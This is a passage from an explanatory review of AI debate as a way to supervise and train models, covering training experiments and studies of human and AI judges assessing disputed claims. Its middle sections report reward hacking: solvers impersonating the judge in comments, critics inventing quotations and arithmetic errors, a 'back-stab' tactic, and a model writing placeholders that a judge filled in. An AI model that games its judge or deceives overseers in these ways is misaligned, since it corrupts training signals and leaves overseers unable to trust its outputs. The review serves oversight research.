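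On the programming questions, when the judge's favourite solution was picked from more candidates, that solution was more likely to win but less likely to be correct. This is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's predictable errors. Adding a critic removed the effect. Arcadia Alignment then picked the most damaging of ten criticisms instead of a random one, which made no measurable difference overall. A follow-up comment on the post suggests that averaging over several criticisms helps much more than picking the most damaging one.

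Picking the most damaging criticism helped on the five programming questions where a critic found an input that broke the program. One question was to find the average number of steps a walker moving at random along the branches of a tree takes to visit every point. The program used a guessed formula, which gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. The winning criticism gave the right value as 4, and the judge was completely convinced. The right value is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first neighbour, one back, and an average of three more to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a wrong calculation, which suggests it wasn't checking the arithmetic.

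With rebuttals, the winning solutions were correct more often for programs and for puzzles from an earlier version of ARC, but less often for Lean proofs. Rebuttals probably mattered more here partly because Arcadia Alignment's critics could not agree with a solution. They attacked correct solutions too, so the proposer had false accusations to answer. Whether the judge reasons before its verdict may also matter. In training experiments in 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped only when they stopped the judge from reasoning first. Arcadia Alignment's judge also answered in a single word, although letting it reason first changed the programming results very little.

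For the Lean proofs, giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate. Lean can check those proofs automatically anyway, so debate would add little in practice.

### A test to run before using debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking their condition on a sample of real tasks before relying on debate. Adding what the later results suggest, the test could go like this:

1. Collect solutions that experts or reliable tests have already marked, including plenty of wrong ones. A few dozen are too few. Even with 976 problems, Elasky and colleagues couldn't rule out gains of less than about 3 to 5 points.
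2. Have the judge mark each solution without any arguments, using the best instructions available.
3. Have the critic mark the same solutions. If it isn't clearly better than the judge, don't use debate.
4. Show the judge the critic's opening statement for each solution. If this doesn't improve its verdicts, don't use debate. Add rebuttals only if they improve the verdicts further.
5. Give the judge some false criticisms of correct solutions, and some false endorsements of wrong ones. If it usually goes along with them, use debate only with critics that are trustworthy for some other reason.

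The test has to use tasks like the ones the debates will cover. With the same gpt-oss models, debate did no better than consultancy on programs but about six points better on mathematics.

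## Can debate supply the reward for training a model?

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate mainly to supply training rewards. A training method succeeds if the model's own answers improve, but most debate experiments don't measure this. Even Arnesen and colleagues, who trained their debaters, measured the judge's accuracy instead.

### How models learn to exploit a fixed judge

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that get higher rewards more common. If the task is verifiable, like a sum or a program with tests, software can set the reward. A fuzzy task, like judging a research plan, has no automatic check, so developers may use another model's verdict as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

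In the post presenting their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to become more important. A single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far more than people could read in time. Even programming can't be judged by tests alone, since they don't measure whether code will be easy to maintain. They also expect developers to have current models judge the next generation, so the judge will often be the weaker model.

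A judge that never changes keeps making the same mistakes. If the judge tends to believe confident statements, a model can raise its reward by sounding confident, which is often easier than solving the problem. Earning high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring, instead of doing the task well, is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training would lead a model to find such weaknesses in any fixed judge, however intelligent.

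One result from Kenton and colleagues suggests why hacking is so easy to learn. A model trained on true answers received noticeably less reward on new mathematics questions than on those it had practised. The drop was much smaller for a model trained to convince a judge. They think a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas different questions need different mathematics.

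A critic trained alongside the solver could help because it adapts. Once the solver learns to bluff, the critic can win more often by exposing the bluffs, and bluffing stops earning the solver rewards. Kenton and colleagues hope this would also prevent worse habits. For example, a coding agent rewarded for altering the tests it is supposed to pass may learn to ignore what users want in other situations.

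### One model in two roles

The experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 used questions similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. Each training debate went like this:

1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays Alice, the solver. It reasons privately and then writes out a solution.
2. The same model plays Bob, the critic. It reads the question and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short criticism.
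3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads all of this and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does so eight times, independently.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of the votes that go to her, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles and leaves the judge unchanged.

The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge model got 66.7% of new questions right when it tried to solve them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

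For comparison, they trained a solver with the same judge and no critic, and another with the true answers as its reward.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a criticism | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

True answers beat the judge alone by 4.7 percentage points, and debate beat it by 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. This figure is uncertain because it depends on a single training run with true answers. The share would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

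Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell, although the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak through many more training steps. This stability matters more than the gain of two points. A developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't know when to stop training, which makes a method that keeps accuracy near its peak much safer to use.

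These results are about whether final answers are correct. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on the stronger claim that a model which has become good at debate is also mostly honest.

### How the solver fooled its judge

Kenton and colleagues detected hacking by tracking how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

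TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.52. If the judge later accepts 69 correct solutions and 28 wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.97, even though the number of correct solutions is still 70, and the MCC falls to 0.14.

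Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that appeared to come from the judge or Bob, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating Alice's steps.

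With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but the impersonation didn't develop. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or hadn't justified, which convinced the judge. He also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. This sometimes won him a vote or two but seldom a majority.

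In most runs, Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but later he hardly ever conceded, because his reward was 1 − r whether or not Alice was right. He behaved the same way when he had instructions to attack every solution.

### Weaker judges and misleading players

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Without a critic, this judge was fooled fastest. One criticism helped, and a rebuttal from Alice helped further. With both, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and a single criticism.

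The debates got uglier. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and put his accusations in bold or capital letters. Alice used similar tactics in her rebuttals. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, so the extra round improved the reward without making either side's arguments more honest.

Kenton and colleagues also told the players to mislead, instructing Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she did, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This happened with and without a critic, but peak accuracy was higher with a critic.

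When Bob had a similar instruction and the judge was weak, he invented arithmetic errors. Training didn't correct this. Alice still improved, but the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. An instruction is easy to override, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

### The critic can exploit the judge too

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, apparently because the judge was impressed by length. Alice's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers fixed this by penalising criticisms over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They now think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

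A word limit stops padding, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a weaker judge. If Bob can't explain it, the judge will reward a wrong solution. Kenton and colleagues regard this as one of the main problems to solve.

Bob's lies are less of a problem than they might seem, because after training, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob can argue unfairly as long as Alice's solutions improve. Kenton and colleagues compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts are. But a critic who can win through forceful rhetoric has less reason to look for real mistakes.

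Bob may also struggle to learn to use what he knows. In a separate experiment, the researchers held Alice fixed and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on making the judge reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too stubborn, or its votes too erratic for Bob to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues made the judge's work harder on the mathematics task by telling it to decide whether the final answer was right, because an answer can be right even if a step is wrong. A judge who accepts that Alice made a mistake may still have to solve the problem to know whether her answer is right, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

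Accuracy also took longer to peak with debate, because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable and only half of each batch of debates trained Alice's solutions. The two skills may interfere with each other if one model plays both roles, but two separate models would need twice the memory.

Simpler alternatives did worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. When Alice was asked to write short numbered steps, her peak accuracy was lower and her accuracy then fell more steeply. Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or used a critic that never learned, did no better than training without a critic.

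The fixed critic's failure matters because the case for debate depends on an opponent that keeps up with the solver. When Arcadia Alignment selected winning solutions from large samples, however, an ordinary critic helped about as much as an optimised one. But its method works on one question at a time, so it can't detect a trick that the solver learns on one question and reuses on the next. Kenton's solver learned such tricks, so the training result is probably the better guide here.

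### Higher accuracy from a worse judge

In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics with a similar format and got a less reassuring result. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both solver and critic, and a much smaller Llama model judged. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke again after the solver's rebuttal.

The solver became more accurate. Both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on true answers. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

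The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned a trick that Wells and colleagues call the back-stab, in which it first said that the solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver kept improving while the judge got worse, probably because of how training uses the reward. The researchers ran eight debates on each question and compared each solver's reward with the average for that question. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it is a poor judge, but correct solutions still receive more reward on average, so training still favours them. The training signal would disappear only if the judge rejected correct and wrong solutions equally often.

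Elasky and colleagues make the related point that endorsing a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Using an overly harsh critic may therefore do less damage than using no critic. But Wells and colleagues trained with only one random seed and one dataset, and they had put more effort into the debate instructions than into those for the comparison.

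The two teams explain the critic's behaviour differently. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, because the critic always gains by attacking and always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic if the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. Kenton and colleagues blame the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own questions were harder and their models more capable, so both the solver and the critic had more to learn.

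Neither explanation is complete, because Kenton's judge still judged well even though the critic also gained by attacking and, in the main experiment, spoke last. Speech length may matter more. Wells's critics could write up to 768 tokens, several times as many as Kenton's, and Kenton's critic dominated the debate when its speeches had no length limit. Nobody has yet tested difficulty, length and speaking order separately with the same models.

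### Can training find the strategies in the theorems?

Both experiments used a simple criticism of a solution, which offers no special protection against obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate offers such protection, at least in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in this form of debate, using questions about the QuALITY stories.

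The training didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover hardly changed. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover split a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou conclude that training can fail to find the strategy that is best in theory, which is a fair warning. But they have thin evidence for their claim that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The models in the transcript seem too weak to play the game, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for only 120 rounds of training. Their debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments.

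### Using debate to train a better teacher

A debate can also improve training without supplying the reward. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels examples and a strong model learns from those labels, in the hope that it will become better than its teacher. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added debate to the teacher's training:

1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, debate each example for three turns.
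2. Four copies of the weak model, Qwen-7B, learn to label the examples from the true labels, each with a different debate to read.
3. The four weak models label new examples, and their average becomes the label.
4. The strong model trains on those labels.

| Dataset | Weak model alone | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels aided by debate | Strong model, true labels | Gap recovered with debate |
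|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 69.2% |
| CosmosQA (common-sense reading) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 56.5% |
| AnthropicHH (which reply people prefer) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 70.0% |

The last column compares the strong model with the weak model alone, so its figures aren't comparable to the 45% in Kenton's experiment. It also makes small gains look large. On SciQ, debate added 1.1 percentage points to ordinary weak-to-strong training. The preference data are the closest to a fuzzy task, but even a model trained on the true labels chose correctly only 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. The gap is so small that recovering 70% of it means very little.

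Much of the benefit came from having several debates. With one weak model and one debate per example, accuracy on SciQ was 91.7%, only 0.2 points above ordinary training. Four weak models that all read the same debate did hardly any better. Lang and colleagues also needed true labels to train the weak models, so the method suits tasks where experts can label some examples but not all.

### From mathematics to summaries and research plans

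Kenton and colleagues want to use debate training for summaries of long documents or of an agent's work, for open-ended research, and for decisions that involve trade-offs between values. Wells and colleagues name research tasks such as interpreting results or designing experiments to test a hypothesis. Several assumptions behind the mathematics experiments may not hold for these tasks.

A competition problem has one right answer, and a decisive error usually makes the answer wrong, so Kenton asked Bob for the single error that changed the outcome. But a long summary nearly always contains some mistake, so a critic who gains by attacking can make true but trivial complaints about every summary. Omissions are already hard to expose with quotations, and a word limit makes this harder. Showing that a summary leaves out the most important finding could take far more than 150 words, because the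 critic has to explain the finding and why it matters.

Research plans add a further problem because good answers can differ. A solver facing a harsh critic might learn to propose only safe, familiar experiments, which are the easiest to defend. Such caution does no harm in mathematics, where an unadventurous proof is as good as any other. Research may be easier to judge in one way, however. If the judge is evaluating the reasoning itself, a bad step exposed by the critic is relevant on its own, and the judge doesn't need to work out a final answer.

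With value trade-offs, there may be no fact that settles the debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge will find it harder to distinguish sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones. Training would also teach the solver whatever priorities the judge has. Carro and colleagues found that debate mostly failed to help weaker AI judges even with factual claims about science and technology, and they see this as a reason for concern about fully automated training.

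The hardest assumption to replace is that developers can measure success. Even without knowing the true answers, a developer would notice a critic winning nearly every debate, but smaller failures, such as a judge believing invented errors, would look like normal training. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. Wells and colleagues mention periodic tests on tasks with known answers.

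A stronger judge's scores may be unreliable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against AI judges that reason before deciding earned high scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge. The models did this by learning to produce outputs that fool judges, and these outputs also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. Periodic tests on verifiable tasks are harder to game, but they would show only how well the judge handles those tasks.

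### Early results on open-ended tasks

Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues, and Arcadia Alignment all list fuzzy tasks as a next step. Related experiments on open-ended writing have so far used setups that change some essential part of debate.

*RLAC* (2025) keeps the trained critic but replaces the judge with a program. One model writes a short biography, a critic names the fact most likely to be wrong, and the program checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets the reward; otherwise the writer does. For eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. The paper also reports that trained critics work better than fixed ones, which supports Kenton's finding.

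The method could suit the factual accuracy side of summarisation, because nobody has to persuade a judge. But it wouldn't penalise a biography that left out its subject's most important achievement.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) removes both the judge and the critic. Several players write summaries of government reports, or stories from a prompt, and then vote on whose work looks suspicious. Over 100 games, GPT-4o tended to rank the work of players who received more votes as worse. The votes could therefore serve as a reward, but the evidence that they track quality comes from an AI judge.

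Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, come closer to open-ended research. They took published papers on machine learning and reduced each to a question, such as how to automate generating research ideas. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters proposed an answer. Two AI analysts then discussed whether its answer matched the paper's idea, and a third AI model decided. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

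Their first version used a single judge, and the model learned to exploit it by writing placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the real paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract and gave full marks. On 177 examples labelled by experts, 15% of the ideas that a single judge accepted were not real matches. The panel accepted no false matches, but it rejected about 70% of the real ones. Salimi and colleagues used the same 177 examples to choose between designs, so the panel would probably make more mistakes on new ones.

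Experts then rated ideas for 30 unsolved questions from doctoral students, on a scale from 1 to 5. Training raised the average rating for novelty from 2.83 to 3.43 and for effectiveness from 2.93 to 3.38, but lowered it for feasibility from 3.29 to 3.13. Part of the gain in novelty may come from having the trained model choose the most novel of ten ideas.

The panel differs from debate in two ways that matter for fuzzy tasks. The analysts never trained, so the model faced no opponent that could adapt to its tricks. They also had a published answer to compare with, which reduced an open-ended question to matching that answer, so a better idea would have received no reward.

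## Can debate help people judge disputed factual claims?

Debate can also help someone who wants the answer to a factual question, such as whether cloth masks work as well as surgical ones. People with questions like this often have an opinion already, unlike the judges in the story experiments, who had no reason to care whether an alien ship worked for bounty hunters. If a judge firmly holds a wrong opinion, the honest debater has to persuade them to give it up.

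### Belief bias

People tend to judge an argument by how plausible its conclusion sounds rather than by how well the argument supports it. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, people may accept the argument "All mammals breathe air, and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" because its conclusion is true, even though the same reasoning would imply that crocodiles are mammals.

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, measured how prior beliefs affect people's ratings of arguments like those on social media. Participants said how far they agreed with eight political claims, such as "abortion should be legal", and rated an argument for each. They rated good arguments above bad ones, but their beliefs influenced the ratings more than argument quality did. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate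 argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that the effect of belief was about three times as large in the first experiment. A later experiment included some incoherent arguments that used almost the same sentences to reach left-wing or right-wing conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning.

A judge with a strong enough belief bias would side with whichever debater they already agreed with. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, thought debate could either correct a judge's bias or make it worse. Honest debaters can correct the bias if judges are willing to adjust when it is pointed out to them. But if judges accept misleading evidence for what they already believe and ignore explanations of its flaws, debaters will win by giving them more misleading evidence.

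### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

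Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round before answering again. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side. The researchers gave the models both reliable web pages and misinformation to cite, and the judges couldn't open any of the pages.

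| Judges | Consultancy: before → after | Debate: before → after | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points (could be chance) |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Debaters also cited conflicting evidence more often than consultants did, and neither relied much on emotional appeals.

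Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

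The comparison with consultancy probably makes debate look better than it is. All 68 judges started with consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Those 51 were about as accurate before the debates as the full group had been before the consultancies, so they apparently didn't know more about COVID-19. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

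Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream group, because many of the claims didn't clearly match either group's views. For example, a strong supporter of masks might reject the claim about cloth masks because it sounds like criticism of masks in general.

The results grouped by judges' initial confidence therefore better show how debate affects firmly held mistakes. When judges were wrong and less than 40% confident, debate corrected 62% of their answers. When they were wrong and at least 70% confident, debate corrected 33% and consultancy corrected 42%, though that difference could be due to chance. So debate was good at protecting correct answers, but it did not correct most of the mistakes that judges were confident about.

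### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. They wrote the questions so that a wrong general belief would tend to lead to a wrong answer. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably misjudge American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

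Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question over three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words. The dishonest debater had to keep defending the false general belief, so it couldn't switch to a vaguer claim that was nearly true. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent, which hadn't yet seen that speech, argued in the same round that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

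In the study, people made 507 decisions across five experiments. Each person read one debate or took part in one consultancy. The table gives the main results, and its last column is adjusted for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

| Method | Sample | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
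| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

In the main debate experiment, 19 of the 92 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. After consultancy, slightly more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one, yet participants' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

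The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The 92 people in the main experiment started about ten points below every other group, so part of their improvement may be recovery from an unlucky start. In two further experiments, people read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%. That gain is still useful, but about four in ten people gave the wrong answer after reading a debate.

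Judges who began with the wrong general belief had the most room to improve. In the main experiment, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, although this change was not significant on its own. More than half still chose the false statement, even though the debater defending it had to deny something as well documented as Concorde.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the underlying belief or only the answer to one question, by asking people a different question afterward. After a debate about policy in the 1970s, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They suggest that the benefit carries over to the new question, because final accuracy was about the same as when people answered the question they had read about. But the rise in accuracy from 50.6% to 58.4% could be chance, and it compares answers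 to different questions.

One reason the gains weren't larger may be that judges couldn't look anything up and nobody verified the debaters' facts for them. Many people have heard of Concorde, but few know how much energy a particular fusion reactor has produced. If one debater cites a record and the other denies it, a judge who doesn't already know the answer has little basis for deciding who is right.

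Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which the judge had something to check. The dishonest debater claimed that quantum computers could quickly solve a notoriously hard problem in logic, and outlined an algorithm for doing so. Each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater quoted the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add to 1, and showed that the algorithm violated it. Everyone who judged the debate identified the honest side.

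### Are several judges better than one?

Carro and colleagues grouped people who had separately read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. Giving more weight to confident people's votes produced 65.3% accuracy, the highest of any method they tried with human judges. In their analysis of confidence, 74% of people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of people overall.

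Voting helps only if most people are more likely to be right than wrong. If three people make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. Even weighted voting reached only 44.4% accuracy when most members of a group started with the wrong general belief.

In one experiment, people became more confident but no more accurate after discussing a debate they had read. The 127 participants talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Seven switched away from the right answer and six switched to it, so accuracy stayed at about 62%.

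Carro's group also suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones, which would be a serious problem for debate. Their evidence comes from an experiment in which they instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, showed them a debate and had them discuss it as judges. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time.

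This is weak evidence that falsehood has an advantage. The difference could be due to chance, and it reversed when the panels included different models with different personas. Copies told to hold a false belief may also have kept it because they took the instruction more seriously, a possibility the paper acknowledges. Among people, neither side had a clear advantage in discussion, and the debates corrected far more people than they misled.

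The panels provide better evidence of conformity. In panels of three identical models, outnumbered judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, partly because the researchers counted a failure to agree as a wrong answer. An organisation that uses several judges should therefore collect their votes before they talk. These experiments didn't test whether juries can also protect against debaters who have learned to exploit judges.

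### Can AI models do the judging?

Model judges could assess far more claims than people could. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. When the researchers gave it personas based on the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't.

Rahman and colleagues see this as a promising way to supervise more advanced models. But it is unclear why the personas helped, because they didn't make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with those people 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one.

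The same team tested 184 climate claims, using only models as judges. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that accepted every claim would have scored well.

The newer study found that debate could help or harm, depending on the model. When models judged without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did.

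Gemma was also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when that case came second. Anyone using a small model as a judge should at least run each debate in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes.

### Using debate for fact-checking

Both studies support showing people a debate rather than advice from a single AI that may be wrong. They don't support publishing a verdict based on one debate, since 30% to 40% of human judgements were still wrong afterwards. A more plausible use is to help a professional fact-checker, who would read the best evidence each debater found, check the sources and decide. Neither study tested this, and it would remove one of the main handicaps judges had in both, which was that they couldn't see the sources.

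When debating disputed factual claims, debaters should quote their evidence instead of summarising it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked claims with help from an AI system. Some saw explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they affected the system's verdict or certainty. These explanations didn't make people rely more on incorrect advice than they did with no explanation. Earlier studies had found that more general summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. These results fit the finding from the story experiments that quotations help judges more than arguments do.

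Fact-checkers also face claims that are less settled than the ones in these studies. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from reliable sources but didn't have experts verify them. For example, they treat it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but this depends on what counts as an organ. A debate could bring out this ambiguity, but not if the judge can only choose "true" or "false". Success is even harder to define for moral questions, which may have no factual answer.

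The debaters also need to know the evidence. In the first weeks of an epidemic, the relevant studies may not exist yet, and two debaters trained on the same older material may make the same mistake. Giving them a search engine would help only if they could tell good sources from bad ones. Rahman and colleagues gave their models a preselected set of pages that included reliable ones for every claim.

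Even with the same evidence, the two sides may not argue equally well. An earlier paper from Carro's group gives its main finding in its title, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). This makes debate look good in experiments where the model already knows the truth, because the model argues more persuasively for the honest side, but if the model believes something false, the wrong side has the advantage. Irving and Askell had raised a similar concern about human debaters, who may lie badly because they dislike lying or lack practice.

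Finally, the judge has to be willing to change their mind. In both studies, the researchers paid participants to read every round and discarded the work of people who rushed or failed checks. Someone scrolling through social media may stop as soon as one debater confirms what they already think. Debate is more likely to help people who are looking for an answer than people who come across a debate by accident.

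### Does debate make false claims look respectable?

A debate gives each side equal space, even if nearly all the evidence is on one side. Readers who had never doubted that vaccines are safe might conclude that experts are divided. Journalists call this false balance, and an AI debater could make it worse by arguing for the false claim more skilfully than its human supporters do.

The two studies provide some evidence against the concern that equal space leads people to treat both claims as equally credible. Debates corrected more people than they misled, and mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study abandoned correct answers much less often after a debate than after a consultancy. If equal space had made both claims seem equally credible, debates should have talked many people out of correct answers. An honest debater can also argue that the evidence is lopsided, which is itself a good reason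 for the judge to favor one side.

Debate still did some harm, as mainstream judges changed about 13% of their initially correct answers to wrong ones. Many of those judges might have kept the right answer if nobody had shown them the case against it. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, because a competent health agency, unlike these consultants, is right far more than half of the time. Neither study compared debate with a short, accurate explanation or measured whether readers came away with a false impression of what experts think.

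The objection is therefore strongest when a claim is well established and few people doubt it. A health agency would probably do better to state the answer and show the evidence than to stage a debate. Debate makes more sense when people are already hearing both sides or don't know which source to trust. Even then, a publisher could use the debate to find the best evidence and publish it with a clear verdict, instead of giving readers two speeches of equal length.

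## Can debate be used for moral, personal and professional decisions?

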